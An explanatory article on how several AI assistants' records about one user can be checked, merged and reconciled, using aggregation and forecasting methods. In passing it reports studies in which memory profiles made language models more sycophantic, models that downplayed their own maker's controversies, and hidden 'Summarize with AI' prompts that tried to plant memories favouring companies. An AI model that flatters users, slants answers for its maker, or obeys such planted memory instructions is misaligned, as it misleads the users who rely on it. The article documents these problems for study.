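| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
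| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have had more effect than the information about the student. Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the user, since the artificial conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is therefore not enough to remove an assistant's memory and see whether its answer changes. A better test would replace the memory with irrelevant text or a record of the opposite opinion.

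In a separate test, the students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics reflected their own views. The test used only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to that student's views on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing. Reflecting a user's views in this way requires a good user model, so a more accurate record could make the answers more one-sided.

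The study is limited because all the participants were students, the models date from 2025, and the memory profiles came from a simple method that may differ from those companies use. GPT-4o judged the answers to the dilemmas and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with working memory systems. They ran 200 sycophancy tests on six models, with no memory and with each of four memory systems. The average failure rate was 19% without memory and between 40% and 45% with it. GPT-5.1 rose from 2.5% to about 8%, while Qwen3-8B rose from 30.5% to between 76.5% and 90%. These tests used stored beliefs that should not have influenced the answer, so the rates don't show how often models fail in everyday conversations.

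Sycophancy can cause disagreement or hide it. If Mara asks two assistants whether she was unfair to a colleague and only one defers to her opinion, they may disagree even though their records about her are identical. If both defer, they will agree with her and each other, and she may take that as confirmation. Jain and colleagues point out that reflecting a user's perspective to some extent may be helpful in personal advice but inappropriate in political discussion, so eliminating it entirely would be the wrong remedy.

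### The provider's interest

No published study appears to have measured whether companies' interests shape what their assistants record about users. The little evidence available is indirect and concerns assistants' answers, incentives and outside interference.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably different companies' models treated news stories about their own maker and about other companies. It found that some models downplay their own maker's controversies. That shows a bias in how they answer questions about their maker, but it doesn't show that they keep distorted records about users.

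Advertising gives companies a reason to influence recommendations. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of how assistants combine advertising with subscriptions, notes that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well, but that concern about commercial influence may reduce users' trust, which gives companies a reason for restraint. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that OpenAI's advertising trial passed $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. It also cites a study in *Science* in which people rated sycophantic answers more highly and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. A company could therefore profit from answers that agree with the user without deciding to distort its record of them.

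The clearest attempts to change memory have come from other businesses. CJR reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons. These prompts told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. If one worked on Mara's travel program, the resulting record could look like an ordinary preference for a hotel chain. Its provenance would show that it came from a web page rather than from anything Mara said or did.

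Mara would have more trouble detecting whether the travel company's own interests influenced a recommendation. She can't change who pays the company commission, and a single booking looks the same whether the program misjudged her or favoured a paying airline. An auditor with access to the program could change the commissions and compare thousands of recommendations. Mara could ask a second program, but if the same airline pays both, they may well agree.

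## Combining conflicting records

Suppose Mara exports the records from all her assistants and gives them to one resolver, which has to answer questions about her without asking her or gathering new evidence. One question is whether she exercises three times a week. Two assistants that read her plans recorded that she does, but a third, which reads her watch's activity log, recorded that she doesn't. The resolver needs a rule for choosing between these records.

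### From the latest record to learned reliability

The simplest rule is to use the latest record, but TANGLE showed that this works badly for people whose habits come and go. With several assistants, dates can also mislead, because they may show when an assistant wrote a record rather than when the evidence arose. If the travel program rewrites its notes in October using bookings from January, its record will look newer than one based on a message Mara sent in September.

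A majority vote would conclude, two to one, that Mara exercises. The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority. If three voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority will be right about 90% of the time. But many people plan more exercise than they do. Suppose 70% of those who don't exercise three times a week plan to. An assistant that relies on plans will usually be wrong about people who don't exercise that often, and adding more assistants of the same kind will make the majority wrong about them more often.

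Another rule is to trust the best single source for each question, such as the watch for exercise and the timesheet for working hours. Someone first has to find out which source is best by checking each one against people whose habits they already know. Because the rule uses no other sources, it also can't answer a question about exercise if the user didn't wear the watch that month.

Weighting the sources by their learned reliability makes use of all of them. For each source, the resolver needs a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the source gives each answer when a particular answer is true. Suppose it has learned these figures from other people:

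| | Plans: yes | Plans: no | Log: yes | Log: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who exercise three times a week | 95% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| People who don't | 70% | 30% | 10% | 90% |

The *naive Bayes* rule combines the sources by multiplication:

**score of an answer = probability of the answer beforehand × probability of each source's report if that answer is true**

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives a probability. If the resolver starts with even odds, the score for "exercises" is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.045. The score for "doesn't exercise" is 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.90, or about 0.22. The probability that Mara exercises three times a week is therefore about 17%, although two of the three assistants recorded that she does.

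The plans are weak evidence that she exercises because most people make them whether or not they exercise. Each "yes" from a plan multiplies the odds that she exercises by only 1.36, whereas the "no" from the log divides them by nine. It would take eight independent plans to outweigh the log. A "no" from a plan would be much stronger evidence than a "yes", since it would divide the odds by six. A confusion matrix can represent this difference, which a single reliability score for each source can't.

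The rule is called "naive" because it assumes the sources make their errors independently, given the true answer. Mara's two assistants read the same plans, so their errors aren't independent. Counting the plans only once lowers the probability from 17% to 13%. The change is small here, but it can be large in other cases.

### A test with five sources

Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky (2026), in *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory*, compared these ways of combining records, apart from the latest-record rule, using 34,560 synthetic cases. Each case pairs an invented person with one of 18 questions, such as how many nights in the past month they slept seven hours or more. A program generated what each person really did over 30 days and then produced five distorted accounts of it:

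- a long-term profile based on the person's behaviour early in the month;
- a planner full of optimistic intentions;
- daily self-reports that overstate sleep, healthy eating and exercise but understate work and social life;
- a log of payments and working hours, which is mostly accurate but incomplete;
- a device log with missing days.

GPT-5.4 extracted an answer to each question from each account, or left a blank, and the resolvers combined these answers. The prompted language models instead read all five accounts and answered directly. The scores come from 8,640 cases not used in training.

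| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, adjusted for the type of person | 80.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 79.8% |
| Best single source for each question | 77.3% |
| Best prompted language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 70.0% |
| Majority vote | 68.8% |
| Most common answer to each question, ignoring the accounts | 57.1% |

The best resolver keeps separate confusion matrices for people with stable habits, people whose habits have changed, and people whose behaviour differs from what they say. It infers each person's probable type from the pattern of answers, but it scored only half a point higher than ordinary naive Bayes.

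Majority voting did worse than the best single source because several biased accounts could outvote an accurate one. However, relying on one source made accuracy less stable. When the researchers halved and doubled the distortions and the amount of missing device data, the accuracy of a rule that always trusted the same source varied by 21 points, compared with less than 5 for naive Bayes.

In one case, an invented accountant called Taylor Ellis had cooked 52 of 92 meals at home, or 57%. The possible answers were under 40%, 40% to 69%, and 70% or more. The planner made home cooking a priority every day, the self-reports put the share at 72%, and the payment log contained food deliveries but no groceries or cooking. All three pointed to 70% or more. Only the profile, which was out of date, gave the right range. The majority vote and the best single source were wrong. Both versions of naive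 Bayes were right because they had learned the sources' typical errors. GPT-5.4 was right when it read the sources without help, but wrong after the researchers described each source's bias.

With a confusion matrix, a resolver can find the right answer even when no source gave it. For example, if people who report 20 or more good nights have usually had between 10 and 19, the resolver can choose the lower range even if no account supports it. In about 7% of cases, none of the five accounts contained the right answer. The best resolver got 36% of these cases right using the accounts' exact values, compared with 23% for always choosing the most common answer.

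### What the language models lacked

The trained resolvers had a large advantage. In each of the study's four sets of people, they learned from the true answers of 216 people, whereas the language models received none. Misreading the accounts explains little of the gap, since GPT-5.4 still scored only 71.4% when it worked from the same extracted answers as the best resolver.

The models mainly lacked figures for how often each source errs and in which direction. Describing the biases in words raised the four models' scores by only 1 to 6 points. Giving GPT-5.4 three solved examples per question raised its score more, from 68.9% to 75.4%, in the one set where the researchers tried it. A language model with better data about its sources might therefore close much of the gap. The resolvers didn't need a huge amount of data, since increasing the training data from 100 people to 216 improved them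 by less than half a point.

Training also gave the resolvers a better way to decide when to abstain. The best one declined to answer when the probabilities of its top two answers were too close. The researchers used a separate group of people to set how close was too close, and treated a wrong answer as worse than no answer. *Coverage* is the share of questions a method answers.

| Method | Coverage | Correct when it answered |
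|---|---|---|
| Best trained resolver | 78.3% | 85.3% |
| Best prompted language model (GPT-5.4) | 95.4% | 71.0% |

Out of 100 questions, the resolver would get roughly 67 right and 12 wrong and abstain on the rest, while the language model would get 68 right and 28 wrong. The model would therefore answer about 17 more questions but get only about one more right. If the resolver had to answer every question, it would get about 80 right and 20 wrong, so abstaining loses 13 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. That makes sense when booking a non-refundable fare but probably not when choosing a seat. On the question about Taylor's meals, the resolver abstained even though its best guess was right.

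This would be harder for real assistants. The study's questions were about what people had done, and the program that generated the cases knew the answers. To learn a confusion matrix for "likes early starts", a company would need people whose true preference it knew, but often the only evidence of a preference is the evidence in dispute. Using a matrix learned from other people also means assuming that Mara errs as they do. If her plans are realistic, the resolver will wrongly discount them. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky say it is not yet known how real users' biases compare with the synthetic ones they used.

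### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, estimates confusion matrices when nobody knows the true answers. A program first guesses each answer, for example by majority vote, and uses these guesses to estimate how often each source errs. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the results settle. A few known answers can help it start well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine two language models' labels for code comments, starting from 400 labels from people.

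*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model assumes each source behaves consistently and that the sources' errors are independent given the true answer. Assistants that share errors violate the second assumption. Mara's two plan-reading assistants would agree on nearly everything, and because of that agreement the method could rate them as accurate and the log that contradicts them as less reliable.

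It also needs a lot of data. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) tested it on between 5 and 3,000 items and found that its accuracy fell quickly when there were few items. A variant that assumed the sources were broadly alike, but let them differ, stayed accurate with far fewer items. Mara's assistants may have only a few dozen questions about her in common. Pooling data from many users would help, but different companies' products hold those records.

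### One remark, counted three times

Mara's remark about starting early had a likelihood ratio of 3, which takes even odds to 3 to 1. Suppose her work assistant saves "likes early starts", and she copies its memory into her home assistant, then copies the home assistant's memory into the travel program. A resolver now finds three matching records. If it treats each one as separate evidence, it counts one remark three times. The odds rise from 3 to 9 and then to 27, and the probability rises from 75% to 90% and then to 96%.

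If Mara then copies the travel program's memory back to the work assistant, that assistant's own conclusion will return to it as apparent confirmation.

Robots that share sensor readings have the same problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that two sets of measurements may be related because one already includes data from the other, or because both rely on the same map or starting assumption. Combining them as if they were independent gives overconfident results. Combining records from two assistants that start from the same stereotype about Mara's age group could likewise count that stereotype twice, even if the assistants never exchange records.

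One remedy is provenance. If all three records point to Mara's message of 3 March, the resolver can count it once. When two assistants share only some of their evidence, and both start from even odds, the rule is:

**combined odds = odds from A × odds from B / odds from the shared evidence**

Suppose both assistants have the remark, with a ratio of 3. The work assistant also has independent evidence with a ratio of 2, and the home assistant has other evidence with a ratio of 4. Their separate odds are 6 and 12. Multiplying them gives 72, but this counts the remark twice, so dividing by 3 gives the correct odds of 24.

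*Distributed Fusion with Multi-Bernoulli Filter based on Generalized Covariance Intersection* (2016) notes that it is often hard to work out what information the sources have in common. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* therefore recommends that robots exchange new evidence instead of finished estimates where possible. In Mara's case, the assistants would pass on her dated message instead of the conclusion "likes early starts", although the message may reveal more about her.

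### Combining records of unknown origin

If the provenance is missing, a resolver can use *covariance intersection*, a method for combining estimates without knowing how much evidence they share. For two estimates of a single number, the formula is:

**1 / combined variance = w / variance of A + (1 − w) / variance of B**

Suppose one assistant estimates that Mara would pay €40 to avoid a dawn flight and another estimates €20, each with a standard deviation of €10 (a variance of 100). If the estimates were independent, combining them would give €30 with a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about €7. Covariance intersection with equal weights also gives €30 but leaves the standard deviation at €10.

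The extra caution is needed because the two estimates may contain the same error. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) points out that in that case the second estimate adds no information, so halving the variance is unjustified. If each assistant does not understate its uncertainty, the combined result will not be overconfident, even if the estimates share errors. Engineers use the method when robots pass information in loops or without a fixed pattern, according to *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022). Users create much the same situation when they copy memories between assistants at will.

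A generalised version works for yes-or-no questions. The resolver raises each assistant's odds to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. For three records with odds of 3, each power is a third, and the combined odds are 3. This is correct if the records are three copies of one remark. But if Mara had made three independent remarks, the combined odds should be 27, and the method would still give 3.

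The resolver can also end up relying on only the more confident assistant. The usual practice is to choose the weight that gives the least uncertainty. For a single number, the resolver then adopts the more certain estimate and ignores the other, a drawback that *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) describes. If that assistant is overconfident, the uncertainty of the combined estimate will be too low.

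Most real collections probably fall between these extremes, with provenance for only some records. According to *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024), methods for combining estimates with no knowledge of how their errors are related are mature, but methods that use partial knowledge are still under active research.

### Majorities that contradict each other

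Voting can fail even if every assistant is equally reliable and has its own evidence. Suppose all three of Mara's assistants agree that she will want the 6:10 flight on Monday if and only if the meeting is important to her and she is willing to fly at dawn for an important meeting.

| | The meeting matters | Willing to fly at dawn if it matters | Wants the 6:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
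| Home assistant | Yes | No | No |
| Travel program | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each assistant's answers are consistent, but merging them by majority creates a contradiction in the shared profile. A program that reads the profile's first two columns will book the 6:10, and one that reads only the last column won't.

This is the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars first described it in courts with several judges, who may find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant breached it, but also that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the difficulty is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more that judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and its negation. No rule for forming the group's judgements can meet all of these conditions:

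- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every possible combination of members' judgements, provided that each member's own judgements are rational in the sense of the last condition.
- *Anonymity*: the result doesn't depend on which member holds which judgements.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a claim depends only on the members' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
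- *Rationality*: the group accepts either each claim or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts everything that follows from its other judgements.

The table is enough to prove this for three assistants. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the rule accepts a claim can depend only on how many assistants accept it. Two assistants accept each of these claims: the meeting matters, Mara is willing to fly at dawn if it does, and she doesn't want the 6:10. So the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because that would mean Mara wants the 6:10 even though the meeting doesn't matter and she isn't willing to fly at dawn.

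Majority voting won't produce contradictions in much of a user model. List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that it can do so only if the claims include a set of three or more that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection from that set can. Mara's favourite seat and her coffee order aren't logically connected in this way. Conditional records such as "fine with early flights if the meeting matters" are more likely to connect claims like this.

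### Ways around the theorem

Giving more weight to reliable assistants abandons the anonymity condition, but List reports a later proof that the only rules meeting the other conditions let one member decide everything. The resolver would still have to take all the connected judgements from a single assistant.

A more flexible option is to give some claims priority. The resolver could take the majority view on whether the meeting matters and whether Mara is willing to fly at dawn, and then derive the rest from those answers. It would book the 6:10, even though two of the three assistants had concluded that she didn't want it. This method can even override a unanimous view. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three agree that the danger is serious, two that the device would work, and two that the loss of pay is bearable.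 Voting on these points leads the group to give up the pay rise, although every worker opposes doing so.

People may also disagree about which claims should take priority. For user models, provenance suggests favoring the claims closest to what Mara said or did.

The resolver could instead leave some questions open. With k claims, a vote can't produce a contradiction if each claim needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. For the three claims about the Lisbon trip, that means more than two thirds, so all three assistants would have to agree. None of the claims passes. List and Pettit warn that a group with such a strict rule would rarely get anything done, but an assistant can ask Mara about the unsettled claims.

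The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgements, not to degrees of confidence. Averaging the assistants' answers gives a 67% probability that the meeting matters, 67% that Mara is willing to fly at dawn if it does, and 33% that she wants the 6:10. These figures are compatible, and the contradiction appears only when the resolver turns each one into a yes or a no. The resolver would do better to store the probabilities and choose yes or no only when it has to act.

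### Merging once or for each task

Long before assistants ran on language models, researchers were trying to combine user models from systems such as online courses, museum guides and shopping sites. *A Survey on User Modeling in Multi-Application Environments* divides this work into two approaches, having every system adopt a common format and using software to translate between formats. Either approach can let a program determine that two records are about the same thing, but not which one is correct.

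Carmagnola, Cena and Gena (2011), in *User Model Interoperability*, give the example of one system that rates a user's interest in art as low and another that rates it as high. The solutions they found mostly relied on provenance. Heckmann's conflict resolvers (2005) applied common-sense rules to information about each record. Other projects scored each record's reliability, based on how a system had derived it, or its credibility, based on which system had supplied it, and kept the record with the highest score. These scores came from rules that people had written, not from measured error rates.

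Some projects avoided keeping a merged profile. In a 2003 design by Niu and colleagues, a program could collect the information other systems currently held about the user and combine it for one purpose. For the Lisbon trip, such a program would gather only the records relevant to Mara's flight. It wouldn't need to store the result, so it would never have to keep a contradictory profile, but it could still make contradictory decisions on different days.

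Carmagnola and colleagues list 13 publications that either didn't examine how to integrate exchanged data or offered no way to handle conflicts in it. They attribute this to how few systems carried out the whole process, and add that those supplying the data often left conflicts for the receiving system to resolve.

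## Settling a conflict by testing it against the person

Two assistants that disagree about Mara's mornings can compare their predictions with the meetings she accepts and declines in the coming weeks, or they can ask her. Both options provide new evidence, whereas every method for combining records uses only existing evidence.

### Why perfectly rational assistants would agree

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people cannot "agree to disagree". His theorem covers people who start with the same probabilities (a common prior), see different evidence and update by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Their estimates must then be equal, even if neither has revealed any evidence.

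The work assistant announces an 80% probability that Mara will accept an 8:00 meeting. The home assistant doesn't know the reason, but a rational program with the same prior must have seen strong evidence to reach 80%. It therefore raises its own estimate from 30% and announces the new one. The work assistant can infer something about the home assistant's evidence from the size of that change. They keep exchanging estimates until an announcement no longer changes anything.

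Mara's assistants don't meet these conditions. Their companies have different customers, so the assistants start with different priors and could still disagree after sharing all their evidence. Language models also follow Bayes' rule only loosely, and the assistants don't normally tell each other their estimates. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls the theorem's assumptions implausible for similar reasons.

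They also point out that assistants can agree without having pooled their information. Suppose the work assistant knows whether Mara will work at home or at the office tomorrow, and the home assistant knows which of the two places her laptop is in. Each assistant considers the two places equally likely for the fact it doesn't know. Mara has to fetch the laptop only if the places differ, so both assistants put the probability that she will have to fetch it at 50%. They agree, but if they shared what they know, they could be certain whether she will have to.

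### Correcting the prediction that is further off

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, replace the common prior with common data. The two predictors can start from any assumptions, as long as both sides accept the same record of outcomes. The algorithm, Reconcile, works like this:

1. Find the cases where the two predictions differ by more than a chosen margin. Stop if these are less than a chosen share of all cases.
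2. Separate the cases where predictor A gives the higher probability from those where predictor B does.
3. In each group, compare each predictor's average prediction with how often the event happened.
4. Pick the predictor and group for which the share of cases times the squared gap is largest, and shift that predictor's predictions in that group by the gap.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose Mara gets offers for 100 early slots. The assistants nearly agree on 60 of them. For the other 40, the work assistant predicts an 80% chance that she will accept, and the home assistant predicts 30%. She accepts 14 of the 40, or 35%. The work assistant is off by 45 percentage points and the home assistant by 5, so Reconcile lowers the work assistant's predictions for those 40 slots by 45 points.

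The algorithm measures accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if Mara accepts and 0 if she declines. The improvement is:

**fall in mean squared error = share of cases corrected × shift²**

Here that is 0.4 × 0.45², or 0.081 over all 100 slots. The assistants now predict 35% and 30%, which is within the 10-point margin, so the algorithm stops. It leaves the home assistant's five-point error alone, since correcting it would gain only 0.001.

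Roth and colleagues prove that the process always ends. If one predictor is higher than the other by more than the margin throughout a group, their averages for that group also differ by more than the margin, so at least one average must be wrong by more than half the margin. Correcting that predictor lowers its squared error by at least a fixed amount. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. At the end, the two predictors differ by more than the margin in less than the chosen share of cases, and neither is less accurate than when it started.

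### What the outcomes leave open

Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees that models will agree, but not that they will be true. They compare a world in which the chance of rain is 50% every day with one in which God picked half of all days at random, before time began, and it rains only on those days. No one could tell the two worlds apart from weather records. Similarly, if Mara accepts half of her early slots, each decision may be a toss-up, or it may depend entirely on how she slept, which neither assistant records. Either way, both assistants would settle on 50%.

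Reconcile also doesn't correct predictions for the 60 slots on which the assistants already agree. If both predict 90% there and Mara accepts only half, their predictions stay the same. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) measured this effect with a modified version of the algorithm, using 25 similarly accurate models on each of four datasets on topics such as income and commuting. Reconciling pairs of models cut the rate of disagreement by 91% to 99.8%. But their error, measured against outcomes in similar cases, fell by only 1% to 5%, because the models shared biases that didn't show up as disagreements.

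Moving each model towards the outcomes of similar cases, whether or not the models disagreed, increased the improvement in the error measure to between 6% and 14%, but accuracy fell by up to 2.3%. The error measure is rough, since a simple majority vote improved it by 8% to 29% without correcting any model.

A single user also provides little data. With 14 acceptances out of 40, the 95% interval for Mara's true rate runs from about 20% to 50%. Those data are enough to reject the work assistant's 80%, but not to distinguish 30% from 45%. For the theoretical guarantee to carry over to new cases, the number of outcomes must grow roughly as 1 / (share³ × margin²). With a share of 10% and a margin of 10 points, that is on the order of 100,000 outcomes.

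Those outcomes also have to be comparable. If Mara asks in September for no slots before ten, her choices in March are weak evidence of what she will choose in October. A company could pool outcomes from many users, but the corrections would be right on average for people like Mara and might be wrong for her. If an assistant never offers her an early slot, it will never find out whether she would have taken one.

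### Better probabilities, worse bookings

Agreement can even make decisions worse. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) prove this in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* with an example of two equally common cases. In a version with Mara, half of her early slots are internal calls, which she always declines, and half are client meetings, which she always accepts. Each assistant books a slot if it estimates a more than 50% chance that she will accept.

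| Early slot | Mara's choice | Work assistant before | Work assistant after | Home assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal call | Declines | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Client meeting | Accepts | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Mara accepts half of all the slots. The work assistant predicts 30% on average and the home assistant 50%, so Reconcile raises both of the work assistant's predictions by 20 points. The work assistant's mean squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and the two assistants now agree exactly. But its decisions get worse. Before the change, it booked neither internal calls nor client meetings, which was right half the time. Now it books the internal calls and still turns down the client meetings, which is wrong every time.

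The example is extreme, since both assistants expect Mara to prefer the kind of meeting she always declines. It works because Reconcile checks only the average over the disputed cases, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average.

Du and colleagues propose an algorithm called ReDCal, which finds cases where the predictions lead to different actions. It corrects the average there, then makes further corrections within the group of cases that lead to each action, so that the expected loss from acting is about right. In tests on everyday photographs and images of skin lesions, ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions more than Reconcile did, but reduced squared error less. To use it, someone must first specify how bad each mistake is, such as how much worse an unwanted early call is than a missed client.

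### Tests on real data

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran Reconcile 4,517 times on data about income, reoffending, crime rates, credit and daily life. They paired models of similar accuracy whose predictions differed by more than 20 points in at least 5% of cases. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was hundreds or thousands, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero. The models also became more accurate. These datasets describe many people once each, so the results don't show how well Reconcile would work on repeated choices by one person.

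The researchers also combined larger sets of models by reconciling them one after another. Simple averaging sometimes produced a lower error, but the reconciled predictions were more robust to bad models. When the researchers replaced models with random guessers, two or three were enough to make a vote inaccurate, whereas Reconcile stayed accurate as long as one good model remained. The order of reconciliation affected the error slightly. On the income data, one order gave an error of 0.155 and another 0.146.

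Averaging has the advantage of needing no outcomes. A standard identity, which Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) use in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, shows how much it helps:

**error of the average = average of the two errors − mean squared difference / 4**

On Mara's 40 disputed slots, the work assistant's original error was 0.43 and the home assistant's was 0.23. Their predictions differed by 0.5, so averaging the predictions gives an error of 0.33 − 0.0625, or about 0.27. This is lower than the work assistant's error but higher than the home assistant's.

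Eaton and colleagues use the identity to prove that several common training methods can produce models that nearly agree without any contact, if the models learn from samples of the same population. Mara's assistants see different parts of her life, so the result doesn't cover them.

### Exchanging predictions instead of records

Reconcile requires a shared set of cases and outcomes. In an agreement protocol, the parties exchange predictions but not evidence, although the predictions can also reveal something about Mara. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a program that have different information about a patient. They take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are close enough, and later learn the outcome.

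Aumann's assumptions can be replaced with a weaker one, conversation calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Conversation calibration requires this to hold for each value of the other side's last prediction too. For example, if the work assistant is calibrated in this way, Mara accepts on 70% of the days when the home assistant says 30% and the work assistant replies 70%. Each assistant can learn to be calibrated in this way from past conversations and outcomes, without knowing how the other works.

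If both sides meet this condition over enough days, they need at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds to come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days. For a margin of 10 points on 90% of days, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If they instead exchange proposed actions and stop when each considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own, the limit is 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values. These are worst cases, and longer conversations guarantee larger gains in accuracy. The method also extends to more than two parties, and only one of them has to be calibrated with all the others.

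However, *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) notes that agents can fall in and out of agreement as they keep talking, so the first agreement may not last. In the laptop example, the assistants agree at once and learn nothing.

Collina and colleagues (2025) identify a condition that rules out such cases. If a model with everyone's information could beat a constant guess, at least one party must be able to beat that guess, at least slightly, using only its own information. Under this condition and a stricter form of calibration, the conversation produces predictions that are, within a small error, at least as accurate as those of the best model in a chosen class that sees all the data. The laptop example doesn't meet the condition because neither assistant can beat 50% alone.

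Language models don't automatically state probabilities that others can use. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, gave pairs of agents different halves of the same maze and had them agree on each move over four rounds. For three of the four OpenAI models they tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves, and for the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini, it worked only slightly better.

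The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each stated probability, taking the previous agent's message into account. This at least doubled success for all four models compared with using the uncorrected probabilities. For GPT-5.4-nano, much of the gain came from learning that the right move was almost never up or left, and a simple rule based on that pattern did about as well. When an agent sent the other agent a full written response, including its reasoning, success fell close to zero in the two models tested this way.

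For Mara's assistants, this suggests that "80% likely to accept" is useful only after someone compares it with how often she accepted when the assistant said 80% before. The same shortage of outcomes limits that comparison. A preference also may not have a correct answer, as the next move in a maze does.

### Choosing what to ask

A direct question can provide evidence that would otherwise take months to collect. Query by committee, a machine-learning method that Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, chooses the question on which several models disagree most. Here are two assistants' estimates of the chance that Mara would say yes to three questions about her trip:

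| Question | Work assistant | Home assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Would you pay €40 more to leave after nine? | 20% | 90% |
| Do you want an aisle seat? | 50% | 50% |
| Would you change planes twice to save €40? | 5% | 15% |

The method picks the question about leaving after nine. Mara is 4.5 times as likely to say yes under the home assistant's model as under the other assistant's, so if she does, someone who had trusted both equally should favour the home assistant's model by 4.5 to 1. Neither assistant knows which seat she wants, but asking her wouldn't help to choose between the models.

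Because the method detects only disagreement, it misses mistakes that all the assistants share. It can also select a trivial question, because a large disagreement about audiobook narrators may matter less to Mara than a small one about a non-refundable fare.

### When an answer is worth the interruption

To take the stakes into account, a resolver can estimate what an answer is worth:

**net value of asking = expected cost of mistakes without the answer − expected cost with it − cost of the interruption**

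Suppose the resolver averages the two estimates and gets a 55% chance that Mara would pay for the later flight. Booking the wrong flight would cost her the equivalent of €30 in money or lost sleep, and a question would annoy her as much as losing €2. If the resolver books the later flight without asking, it has a 45% chance of being wrong, for an expected cost of €13.50. If her answer were always right, asking would save all of that, for a net value of €11.50 after subtracting the €2 for annoyance. If her answer were right only 90% of the time, an expected cost of €3 would remain and the net value would be €8.50.

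If the assistants instead gave estimates of 90% and 98%, the average would be 94% and the expected cost of not asking would be only €1.80, less than the cost of the interruption. With answers that are 90% reliable, asking would save nothing, because neither answer would change the booking. Even if Mara chose the early flight, the resolver would still estimate that she more likely wanted the later one.

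The same answer may also help with later trips. If it would save €1.80 on each of ten similar trips, it is worth one €2 interruption, provided her preference lasts that long.

How much an interruption will bother Mara is harder to estimate. It depends on what she is doing, how many questions she has already had that day, and whether another assistant has just asked the same thing. If she often ignores questions about seats but answers those about departure times, an assistant can take that as a sign that she minds the seat questions more.

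Disagreements that remain after a process like Reconcile are good ones to ask a person about. Roth and colleagues suggest giving such cases more time and human judgement, which is practical if there are few of them. If the disagreement is about a calendar, the obvious person to ask is Mara.

### Questions that create their own answers

How an assistant phrases a question affects how reliable the answer is. "You like early starts, so shall I book the 6:10?" encourages the user to say yes. "Would you rather take the 6:10 for €80 or the 9:30 for €120?" gives the user both options and their prices.

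Suppose that 90% of people who prefer the early flight would choose it in response to either question. Among those who prefer the later flight, 60% would choose the early one after the leading question, but only 20% would after the neutral question, which shows both flights. Choosing the early flight then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 after the leading question and 4.5 after the neutral one. From even odds, the probability that Mara prefers the early flight rises to 60% in the first case and 82% in the second. An assistant that treats both answers alike will be too confident after the leading question.

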